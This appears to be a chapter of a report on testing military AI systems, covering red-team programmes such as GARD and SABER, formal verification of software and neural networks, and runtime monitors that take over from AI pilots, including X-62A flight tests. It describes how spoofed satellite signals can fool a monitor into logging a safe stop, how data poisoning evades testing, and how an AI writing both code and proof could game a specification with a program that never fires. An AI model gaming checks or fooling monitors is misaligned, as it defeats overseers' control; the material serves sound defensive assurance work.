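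The researchers applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They took the starting conditions for 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft from a statistical model of US air traffic, and let the search control how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. In 18 encounters the search found a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one of these, a pilot was told to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. When the pilot began to climb, the other aircraft was above.

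The 18 per cent is the share of encounters in which a directed search found a near collision, not an accident rate. In ordinary simulations of nearly six million encounters, a later prototype had a near collision in about one in 5,700. For the 82 encounters where the search found no near collision, the researchers could not tell whether one was impossible or the search had missed it. They reported their findings to the ACAS X developers while the system was still changing.

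They also ran the search on two systems at once, looking for encounters in which ACAS X failed and the older system did not. Testers could compare new and old versions of a weapon's software in the same way. But an enemy may choose a manoeuvre that ordinary pilots almost never make, so the method must change before it can represent one. Testers could replace the probability of each event with an estimate of how hard it would be for the enemy to cause.

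### GARD, SABER and the Pentagon's AI office

DARPA created its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) because earlier defences protected only against specific, predefined attacks. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, the programme's main products for researchers include a virtual testbed called Armory, a toolbox of attacks and defences, a dataset for studying physical patches that confuse object detectors, and some practice defences. Researchers can use Armory to test their defences against known attacks and vary the scenario, according to DARPA (2021). This makes results repeatable, but the 13 broken defences showed that testing against known attacks is only a first step.

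DefenseScoop (March 2024) reported that DARPA had passed defensive tools from GARD to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon office responsible for issuing guidance on testing AI. Procedures for using such tools seem to have lagged behind. In *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Alexander (2023) listed the requirements for AI red teams as a research priority and warned that the armed services might field AI-enabled systems before testers could define adequate tests. In March 2025, Bastian said that no organisation in the Department had proper guidelines to certify, accredit and employ AI red teams. Bastian had some reason to stress this gap because he was inviting proposals for a programme to fill it, but Alexander had no such programme to promote.

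DARPA's SABER programme is meant to build a red team that can serve as a model for others and try it on existing systems under realistic conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrated attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the AI's inner workings. These demonstrations may therefore exaggerate what an enemy could do in the field, but they may also understate it, because few researchers have combined deceptive objects with hacking and jamming.

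The 24-month plan has two nine-month exercises, one with an autonomous ground vehicle and one with a drone, and each includes four experiments. Bastian gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled to be comparable, and the θ weights add up to one. If an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 10 km/h, P is 0.5. With T at 0.4, C at 0.3 and equal weights, R is 2.5. The red team's target for the third experiment is an R 20 per cent above its baseline. It could achieve that by halving its preparation time, which would raise R to 3.0 without slowing the vehicle any further. P, T and C are therefore more informative separately than combined.

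The measures also miss much of what matters for safety. The main measure for the drone is its mission failure rate, so a drone that gives up and flies home counts the same as one that strikes the wrong vehicle. SABER also excludes attacks that only cut a radio link, because it deals with effects on the AI.

According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will work at several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", and DARPA will measure the computing power it uses. The assessment will cover the decisions of a human on the loop as well as the machine's. The red team will share its findings with the system's developers, but making the systems more robust is outside the programme, so it leaves repairs and retests, the last two steps of the cycle, to others.

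*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems. Results from the exercises do not appear to be public.

### When a red team finds nothing

A red team that breaks a system proves that it can be broken, but a team that fails proves much less, because it may have lacked skill, time or luck. The 3/n rule does not apply here because red-teaming is a directed search. Only a mathematical proof can rule out every attack of a given kind, and such proofs have their own limits.

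The team may also have made wrong assumptions about the enemy, a risk the Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook. If the team assumes that the enemy cannot touch the training data, nobody will look for poisoned images. Poisoning is difficult to test even when testers think of it, because the attack happens before the model is finished. *AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes government-led red-team exercises at AI companies, says it is unclear how to red-team the poisoning of pre-training data. DARPA plans to test poisoned data pipelines in SABER, but does not guarantee that developers will retrain their models on data the red team has corrupted.

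Testers can best answer these objections by reporting the effort and access behind a result. "No vulnerabilities found" could mean that someone tested the system for an afternoon. If six specialists had the model's weights for 30 days, could query it without limit and still could not make it attack a friendly truck, an official has learned something about how much effort an attack would take. Tseng and colleagues reported how much computation each attack used, so readers can see that their defences made some attacks harder without stopping them. But such estimates go out of date quickly, because better tools reduce the effort needed for the same attack.

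Testers can also estimate how many flaws remain by comparing what two independent teams find. Suppose one finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 15 are probably about half of the total, or 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five probably remain unfound. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are much harder to find than others, and an enemy needs only one of them. Even so, a rough estimate is a better basis for a decision than none. *AI Integrity* notes that traditional red teams tend to know hacking but not machine learning, while specialists in attacks on models may lack the skills of a state's intelligence service. Two teams with the same background would probably miss the same flaws.

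Outsiders may never see any of these numbers. Participants in SABER's exercises need a Secret clearance or higher, and DARPA must approve any publication. These restrictions are reasonable because a detailed report on how to deceive a fielded drone would help an enemy do it. But secrecy can keep other programmes that use the same recogniser from learning about its flaws, much as Patriot crews in 2003 did not learn about the false tracks seen in Jordan. Programmes could share the details with cleared engineers and publish only the red team's access and effort and the number of serious flaws still unresolved.

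## What formal methods can prove

When a red team fails to break a weapon, a more skilled team might still succeed. Formal verification can remove this doubt for some properties. It proves mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried.

Suppose a missile's software compares two 32-bit numbers, the distance it has flown and the distance at which it may arm, and fails only when they are equal. Random tests would hit that case about once in 4.3 billion tries, so a million of them would almost certainly all pass. Testing all of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second. A proof can cover every pair in a few lines, because it only has to consider whether the first number is smaller than the second, equal to it or larger.

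### Static analysis, model checking and theorem proving

Static analysis searches code for errors without running it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists undefined variables and unreachable code among the errors that static analysis can find. The designers of the drone that could fire after its operator had ordered it home might add a line that cancels permission to fire. If a programmer put that line after a statement that always ends the routine, the drone would still pass every test in which nobody ordered a return during an attack. A static analyser would flag the line as unreachable before any test flight, but it probably wouldn't detect a line that cancelled the wrong permission.

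In model checking, engineers build a simplified model of the system with a finite number of states, and a program explores every state the model can reach. For a weapon with a safety interlock, the model might record whether the interlock is set, whether the software has accepted an order to fire and whether the weapon has been released, which gives eight states. The engineers then specify a rule, such as that the weapon never releases while the interlock is set. Suppose the software checks the interlock when it accepts the order and releases the weapon half a second later. The program will report that if a technician sets the interlock after the software accepts the order, the weapon can still release. Physical tests could miss this fault because testers might never set the interlock within that half-second. Once the engineers move the check to the moment of release, the program can confirm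 that no sequence of states breaks the rule. Larger models are harder to check because the number of states grows quickly, and a model with 40 yes-or-no variables can have about a trillion.

Theorem proving can handle systems that have no fixed size. A person or an AI writes a proof, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. For example, engineers might want to prove that a weapon never acts on a cancelled order, however many messages are waiting in its queue. They prove that this holds for an empty queue, and that if it holds for a queue of a given length, it still holds after one more message arrives. Together, the two results cover queues of every length. Proofs like this have traditionally taken experts a lot of time.

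### A helicopter that a red team could not take over

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme tried these methods on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A red team broke into the original version within an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* recounts that the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

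The helicopter has a flight computer and a mission computer, which runs the radio and camera. All the mission software ran together on Linux, so an attacker who got into one part could reach the rest. Boeing's engineers divided it into compartments on top of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Researchers had already proved that seL4's code does what its specification requires, and that a program in one compartment cannot change another's data without permission. The camera software stayed on Linux in its own compartment, because nobody expected it to withstand an attack. The team also used a model checker on the rules for sharing control, to verify that the helicopter would obey a command, such as setting a new waypoint, only from a ground station with the authority to give it.

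According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the red team then had six weeks to attack the new version, with access to the source code and all the documentation, and failed. Next, the engineers gave the team full control of the camera compartment, but the team could not get out of it. In February 2017 the team repeated the attack in flight with people on board. Cofer and colleagues report that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of the software.

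This is stronger evidence than a proof or a red team alone, because the attackers also looked for mistaken assumptions behind the proofs. But DARPA goes too far when it writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera compartment. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the link between the proofs and the security of the whole system "remains informal". The flight computer still ran a commercial operating system without such proofs, and radio jamming was out of scope. Nobody attacked a helicopter with the same compartments on an unverified kernel, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the proofs rather than the redesign.

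The approach is promising for AI because engineers can contain a program without understanding it. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports that, during a simulated surveillance mission, it ran unmodified software for coordinating several drones in a compartment on seL4. In a weapon, a similar design could prevent a neural network from altering the software that controls missile release, but it would not show whether the network's choice of target was right.

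### How to verify a neural network

Proving something about the network itself requires a different kind of calculation. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 if it is not. Consider a network with two of them:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose y is a steering command, and the engineers need to prove that it never exceeds 1.5.

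The simplest method is to track the range of each quantity. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method doesn't account for the fact that the two units cannot both be positive at once.

Splitting the problem according to which input is larger brings that fact back:

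| Case | First unit | Second unit | y | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| x₂ ≥ x₁ | 0 | x₂ − x₁ | x₂ − x₁ | 1 |

The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1, and the claim is proved.

Every ReLU can be on or off, so each additional unit can double the number of cases to check. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations are impossible, as in the toy example, but a tool still has to determine which ones.

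Better bounds can avoid much of this work. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its two end points. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, which proves the claim without splitting. In larger networks the bounds are usually looser, so a tool splits one unit, recalculates the bounds, and splits again only where the claim is still undecided.

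### From collision avoidance to 138 million parameters

Tools that combine such bounds with splitting did best in the 2026 competition for neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes how 13 tools performed. In each case, a tool received a network and a property and had to prove the property or find an input that violated it before time ran out.

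The classic test of formal methods uses ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each of its 45 neural networks has 300 units, takes five numbers that describe the aircraft's situation, and scores five possible manoeuvres. One property is, roughly, that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. When researchers first checked these properties, some cases took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case, proving the property in 139 and finding violations in 47. The violations are also useful because the tool supplies an input that causes the error.

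A weapon's control network could also be well suited to formal verification if it takes only a few numbers as input. On the XQ-58A, for example, engineers could try to prove that the network never commands the dangerous combination of a hard pull and a fast roll at any speed and altitude in the approved range.

Such proofs cover one output at a time. A sequence of instructions could still end in a near collision even if each one satisfied its property, for instance because a pilot responds too late, as in the ACAS X stress tests.

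The competition also included much larger networks. These are the results of its overall winner, α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognisers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor object recognisers | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| General image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
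| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16 has about ten thousand times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. As recently as February 2025, the Department of Defense gave a 10,000-neuron network from 2018 as its example of what a tool could verify. But a network's size is a poor guide to what a tool can prove about it. The traffic-sign recognisers are far smaller than VGG16, yet the winning tool could not prove any property of them. In 36 of the 45 cases, the tool showed that the property was false by finding a permitted change to the pixels that made the network misclassify the sign.

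### What AI changes about the cost

Formally verifying ordinary software used to be too expensive for most programmes. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, puts the total work on it at about 25 person-years, including design and new research. That is about 350 lines of code per person-year. The group thought it could do the job again in less than ten person-years.

AI has sharply reduced the effort needed to write formal proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that the leading models of late 2025 became markedly better at this work. Formal proof suits these models because a proof is hard to find but easy to check, and a proof assistant will reject a wrong one however convincing it looks.

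Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave a general coding agent the statement of a theorem and did not restrict how it wrote the proof. The proof assistant returned any errors, and the agent could try up to 30 times. Other checks blocked cheats such as marking a theorem as accepted without proving it. The agent proved all 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time, and 217 about the standard libraries of the Rust programming language. Earlier automatic systems had proved 12 to 48 per cent of theorems on mostly easier problems. Human proofs of the Iris theorems were already public, so the model's training data may have included some of them. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) reports that a leading agent passed 94 per cent of a different set of software-verification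 goals.

Verifying whole systems is also becoming affordable. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents verified the kernel of xv6, a small teaching operating system, in 102 days. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including cloud computer hire or salaries. The work still took 6,058 human prompts, or about 59 a day. The comparison with seL4 is a little unfair, because the seL4 team had to invent many of its methods, but the difference is still very large. Researchers have also begun to compete on price. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) reports costs up to 30.9 per cent lower than those of the strongest alternative.

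A weapons programme could therefore verify much more of the conventional code around its AI model, and the scarce skill would become deciding what to prove. An AI that writes both the software and the proof could satisfy the rule that a weapon must not fire while the interlock is set by writing a useless program that never fires. If the AI writes the rule as well, it might leave out the difficult cases. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* recommends reviewing specifications carefully and testing them, including with fuzzing. A simple test is to give the checker a program with a known fault and see whether the specification rules it out.

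### From a proof to a safe weapon

A proof shows that a weapon is safe in battle only if all of these are true:

1. The proof is correct.
2. The model in the proof matches the real weapon.
3. The range of inputs covers what the weapon will meet on the battlefield.
4. The property captures what safety requires.

There is little reason to doubt a machine-checked proof about conventional software. Neural network verifiers deserve more suspicion, because most give an answer without a proof that another program can check. In the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Vibecheck, the runner-up, gave none, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote much of it. Another tool, ACT, proved all 200 properties of a set of image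 recognisers, while the winner proved only 123. ACT may have a better method or a bug. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require checkable proofs. Until then, a weapons programme could at least run two tools written by different teams.

It is less certain that the model matches the weapon. Most verifiers use exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the Department of Defense warns that many AI models use low-precision arithmetic. If a tool proves that a steering command never exceeds 1.4999999, rounding might still push it past 1.5. Engineers can allow for this by proving a stricter limit, such as 1.4. Physical faults are harder to allow for. A model checker treats an interlock as either set or clear, but a real switch can corrode and give the wrong reading. At Lohatlha, even a perfect proof of the gun's software would have remained true while the barrels swung round on a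 broken link. The Department of Defense accepts in its guidebook on autonomous systems that formal verification may not suit functions that involve complex interactions with the physical world.

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and engineers can state the full range of each and verify the network across all of it. A camera image can have 150,000 inputs, and almost every combination of them is meaningless noise. Researchers therefore start from a real image and prove that small changes to it will not alter the label. The indoor recognisers in the table had to tolerate camera movements of, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre, which a drone flying at 30 metres a second covers in a third of a microsecond.

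Proofs that cover a wider range of changes to an image are harder to obtain, and networks trained to allow them are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained specifically to make proofs easier. One classified 83.5 per cent of 10,000 small photographs correctly, and for 66.0 per cent a tool could prove that changing each pixel by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels would not make the answer wrong. A similar network classified 57.2 per cent correctly, and the tool could prove the same for changes of up to 8 levels in 35.5 per cent. A bus that turns slightly or drives into shade can easily change the image by more than 8 levels per pixel.

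A proof for each of 10,000 images covers a vast number of variations, but someone still has to choose the images, and that sample can be as unrepresentative as any test set.

### Why "do not attack a civilian" resists proof

The biggest obstacle is stating the property to be proved, because engineers can prove only what they can write in terms of quantities the software has. "Stay inside this area" is easy to write because the drone calculates its own position, and that position must always lie inside a polygon with known corners. But the proof depends on the drone's navigation. If an enemy fakes satellite signals, the drone could leave the area while its calculated position stays inside.

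Engineers cannot translate "Do not attack a civilian" into a formal specification. The camera provides brightness values, so they would need a rule that states which of all possible images show a civilian. If they could write that rule, they could put it straight into the weapon and would not have to train a recogniser. The Department of Defense adds that engineers can check conventional software against a specification throughout development, but can check a learned system's behaviour only after training.

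No rule based on images alone can always tell a civilian from a fighter, because the difference is not always visible. Civilians lose their legal protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. The same picture could show a farmer digging a ditch or a fighter burying a mine, and any such rule would classify both the same way.

Engineers can prove that small changes to an image do not alter the label a recogniser gives it, but this is a much weaker property than labelling images correctly. For example, a recogniser that labels every image "missile launcher" has this property.

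| Property | Can engineers write it precisely? | What a proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon never releases while the interlock is set | Yes, as states of the software | Whether the switch reports its position correctly |
| The drone never fires after receiving a return order | Yes, as an order of messages | Whether the order arrives |
| The drone stays inside this area | Yes, as coordinates | Whether it knows where it is |
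| Small changes to this image do not alter its label | Yes, as limits on each pixel | Whether the label was right |
| The drone does not attack a civilian | No | There is nothing precise to prove |

The return-order property came from an analysis of unsafe control actions, which is a good source of properties to prove. But people's decisions raise the same difficulty as images. Cofer and colleagues treated any command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would destroy the helicopter. This is reasonable for a security proof, since the designers cannot know in advance what a commander will need. A proof based on that assumption would not have saved Nathan White, because an authorised director gave the order that led to the Patriot launch.

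Engineers can partly ensure that a weapon is safe by combining properties that they can specify precisely. For example, they can require a drone to attack only inside a set area, between set times, with valid permission and with no more than two missiles. They can prove that the software keeps these limits, or build a simple monitor that enforces them in flight. The limits reduce the harm a bad target recogniser can do, but the choice of target within them still depends on the recogniser. If the area contains a village, the drone could mistake a school bus for a target and attack it without breaking any of the four limits.

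## Runtime monitors that take over from the AI

A drone's software can enforce a boundary or an altitude limit in flight even if nobody can prove anything about the AI that is flying. The usual method is runtime assurance, which has four parts:

- an untrusted controller, such as a neural network, which normally flies the drone
- a monitor, which keeps checking whether the drone can still avoid breaking a limit
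- a trusted backup controller, which performs a simple manoeuvre such as stopping or turning away
- a switching rule, which sets when the backup takes over and when it gives control back

Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. They must design a separate switching rule for each system, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains.

The untrusted controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Then the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues,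 2021) uses this rescue to introduce the method.

The instructor was supervising and saw the danger, but had no way to fly the student's jet. A kill switch would not have helped, because an aircraft that loses its controls keeps falling. Runtime assurance performs a safe manoeuvre without anyone having to press a button. However, it responds only to dangers that engineers have written into its rules, whereas a supervisor might notice others, such as smoke from the engine.

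### When a drone has to start braking

A car doing 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to show that a monitor has to act while the backup can still work. For a drone flying straight at a forbidden boundary, the distance it needs is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t is the delay before braking starts and a is the deceleration. At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and 5 m/s² of braking, the drone covers 10 m during the delay and 40 m while it brakes. The monitor must therefore act 50 m from the boundary. If the measured position could be wrong by 10 m, it must act at 60 m.

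The distance grows quickly with speed, reaching 180 m at 40 m/s even with no position error. A tailwind that cuts the braking to 4 m/s² adds 10 m to the original 50 m. In a monitor designed for calm air, that extra distance would use up the whole margin for position error.

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it has to turn. The radius of a level turn is v²/(g tan φ), where v is the aircraft's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 km. The aircraft also covers some distance while rolling into the turn.

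All these margins fail if the position signal is false. Suppose an enemy's fake satellite signals make the drone appear 200 m further from the boundary than it is. The monitor brakes when the drone seems to be 60 m short of the boundary, but it is already 140 m past it. The drone stops 190 m inside the forbidden area, and the log records a safe stop 10 m outside. A wider margin helps only if it is larger than the position error. A better defence is probably to compare the satellite position with an independent estimate, such as one calculated from the drone's speed and heading since take-off.

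A missing signal is less of a problem because the monitor can detect it and start the backup, but the backup must then work without satellite navigation. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) lists the loss of GPS among the events that could take a test aircraft out of its permitted airspace.

### Safer tests and safer use

Runtime assurance makes it possible to test an AI before anyone has good evidence that it is safe. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues warn that assuring the safety of an autonomous controller by traditional methods may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. The Department of Defense notes in its guidebook that a monitor lets testers explore more aggressive behaviour without risking a catastrophe. Testers can also replace the AI without verifying the monitor again, because the monitor does not depend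 on how the AI works.

Once a weapon is in service, a monitor can limit the harm from errors that testing missed. It can also reveal those errors if it records every intervention. Suppose a drone completes 500 flights without an accident, and the monitor takes over on 40 of them. By the 3/n rule, the accident rate is probably below 1 in 167, but that rate is for the AI and monitor together, so engineers can learn little from it about the AI alone. The log, however, shows that the monitor had to intervene on 8 per cent of flights. If 30 of the 40 interventions took place in strong wind, engineers have found a hazard before it caused an accident.

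The log also shows how much the drone's safety depends on the monitor. If the monitor fails in 1 of every 1,000 cases where the AI needs it, the accident rate is 0.08 × 0.001, or 1 in 12,500 flights. The true rate could be much higher if one fault, such as a false position, causes errors in both the AI and the monitor.

### AI pilots in a real F-16

The best-known tests of this kind used the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 belonging to the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Its safety system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the jet nears a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The limits can cover airspeed, g-force, roll rate and the angle at which the wings meet the air. They are narrower than a normal F-16's, which leaves the pilot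 room to recover.

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) began with AI agents flying simulated F-16s. Defense News (2024) reports that the agents won all five of their dogfights against human pilots, but that their developers had not yet trained them to follow safety rules or avoid breaking the jet. The developers added such rules before live flights. An official update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) lists collision avoidance, combat training rules and clear lines of fire among the requirements.

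Between 1 and 16 December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A 12 times. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, ACE agents dogfought simulated opponents, while agents from the Laboratory's own programme fought a simulated enemy at longer range. Engineers could switch between agents in minutes, and update one and fly it again within hours. An official attributed this speed to the safety trips, which let each update fly without raising new airworthiness problems.

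In September 2023 the AI flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first such test in the air. The X-62A began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart, which would leave a safety pilot very little time to prevent a collision.

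The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of almost 5,000 per flight (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The Department of Defense dates the flights to between December 2022 and September 2023, but *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, places all of them before the dogfights.

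Kohler reports that during the dogfights the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI. Defense News reports more broadly that the pilots never had to take over flying, which would also rule out automatic trips, since a trip hands control to the pilot. The Air Force's own statement is narrower. The number of trips does not appear to be public, and officials declined to say how often the AI won.

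Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every flight was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. This seems a fair description of the AI combined with its trips and pilots, but it doesn't show how safe the AI would be alone. Even if the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without a serious error would rule out only error rates above about one flight in seven. The tests also left out real sensors, hostile interference and uncooperative opponents, as *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. According to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), the school's commandant said there was still no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

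### A pilot who tried to break the limits

In September 2024 a human pilot took the part of the untrusted controller on the X-62A and deliberately tried to break through its limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe 14 tests over five flights of a monitor called Guardrails. Most monitors switch abruptly to the backup. If they switch back as soon as the danger has passed, the AI may head for the limit again, and control can jump back and forth. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a safe course. Guardrails instead blends the two sets of commands:

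command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is roughly the smallest margin the jet would have left if it began its backup manoeuvre now, and β sets how sharply control shifts near the limit. When β is 1, the pilot has 95 per cent of the control at a margin of 3, 63 per cent at a margin of 1 and none at zero. The backup was a level turn of up to 180 degrees.

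The monitor kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and inside its permitted airspace, even though the pilot tried to break those limits. The software capped commands at 4 g, but the jet exceeded that by fractions of a g because its response was more complicated than the software's model assumed. The jet also bobbed near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them. Giving the backup more control would reduce the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some authority.

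In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and none of the monitor's limits covered this. Singletary and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate, which is reasonable for altitude and airspace but overstates the results for g-force. Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of technology. Still, a hostile pilot tests a monitor much better than an AI that seldom goes near the limits.

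### Flights in 2026

Lockheed Martin has since tested a missile-evading AI on the X-62A. The Aviationist (2026), drawing on the company's press release, reports more than 100 test points and software updates within hours. The trials included a different kind of monitor, which measured how closely the AI's behaviour in flight matched its behaviour in simulation. In principle, this could give a warning well before the aircraft nears a limit. The release gives no figure for how often the two differed.

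In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 with an added autonomy kit at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot aboard can change between human and AI control with a switch. The next programme will test several AI agents in combat beyond visual range, to prepare for teams of uncrewed aircraft. Those aircraft will have no safety pilot, so they will rely more on automatic backups.

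### Finding out why the backup took over

A log of interventions records when a drone nearly broke a limit, but not why. Engineers need cognitive instrumentation to find the reason. It records what the system detected, how it represented its surroundings and which steps led to its choice. The Department of Defense recommends building this instrumentation into the system and using it in testing and operation.

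Suppose a monitor stops a drone at the edge of a village that it must not enter. The records could point to several causes:

| What the records show | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The drone's estimated position was 80 m from the position on the range's radar | Faulty navigation | Fix or replace the sensor |
| The position was right, but the recogniser labelled a bus in the village as the target | Too few buses in the training data | Add images and retrain |
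| The position and label were right, but the planner chose a short cut through the village | Poor planning algorithm | Penalise routes near the boundary |
| The planner used the wrong coordinates for the village | Coding or data-entry error | Correct the software or the map |

Without the records, engineers might retrain a recogniser that was working properly. They would also see the same intervention again, because the monitor hides the effects of a fault but does not remove the fault.

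The main practical difficulty is the amount of data. Uncompressed high-definition video from just one camera at 30 frames a second takes up about 670 gigabytes an hour. A programme could save full records for only the 30 seconds before each intervention, about 6 gigabytes of video, but it would lose evidence of errors the monitor missed. The Department of Defense also warns that recordings may not be enough to explain an AI component.

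### The monitor can fail too

A monitor adds software and cost, and gives an enemy more ways to attack. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one if a simpler controller could do the job alone. A monitor also needs its own verification. Engineers may be able to prove that its code is correct, but the proof will depend on a model of the aircraft, and the g-force results show how such a model can be slightly wrong. An error in data that the monitor shares with the autopilot could be worse. A monitor that relied on the same miscalculated weight and centre of gravity as the YFQ-42A's autopilot might not have detected a problem before the crash.

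Testers should therefore test the monitor before they test the AI. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues planned to do this for a neural network that would fly an aircraft into formation with another. A scripted controller would first fly towards the limits on purpose, and the other aircraft could be simulated until the team trusted the collision avoidance. The aircraft's safety trips and a pilot would back up the monitor.

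Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checking the backup's commands during operation, as well as the AI's, can replace verifying the backup in advance, although somebody still has to verify the checks. In their simulations, groups of F-16s avoided collisions even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

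### Limits on targets are harder to write

A monitor can compare a drone's position with a boundary because both are numbers. To prevent an attack on a school bus, the monitor would have to recognise the bus, so it would have the same weaknesses as any other recogniser. A second recogniser could block some mistakes, but the two could share a weakness, as Shaya's two radar networks did.

Engineers can write indirect limits instead. For example, the drone could hold fire at unfamiliar viewing angles, or when the label keeps changing from one frame to the next. These rules catch some unreliable labels, but they would miss a steady, confident error from a familiar angle.

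The backup for a targeting decision is simple because the weapon can hold fire. Waiting usually does little harm when the target is a parked vehicle, but a missile-defence battery that waits may let a real missile through.

### Taking over in the middle of a fight

An aircraft under attack may need a manoeuvre that its monitor forbids. Suppose a turn beyond the g limit has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the aircraft, while a gentler turn leaves a 20 per cent chance that a missile will hit it. A monitor that enforces the limit would make losing the aircraft much more likely. Lockheed Martin's missile-evasion tests required the X-62A to fly at its permitted limits, where this conflict is most likely to arise.

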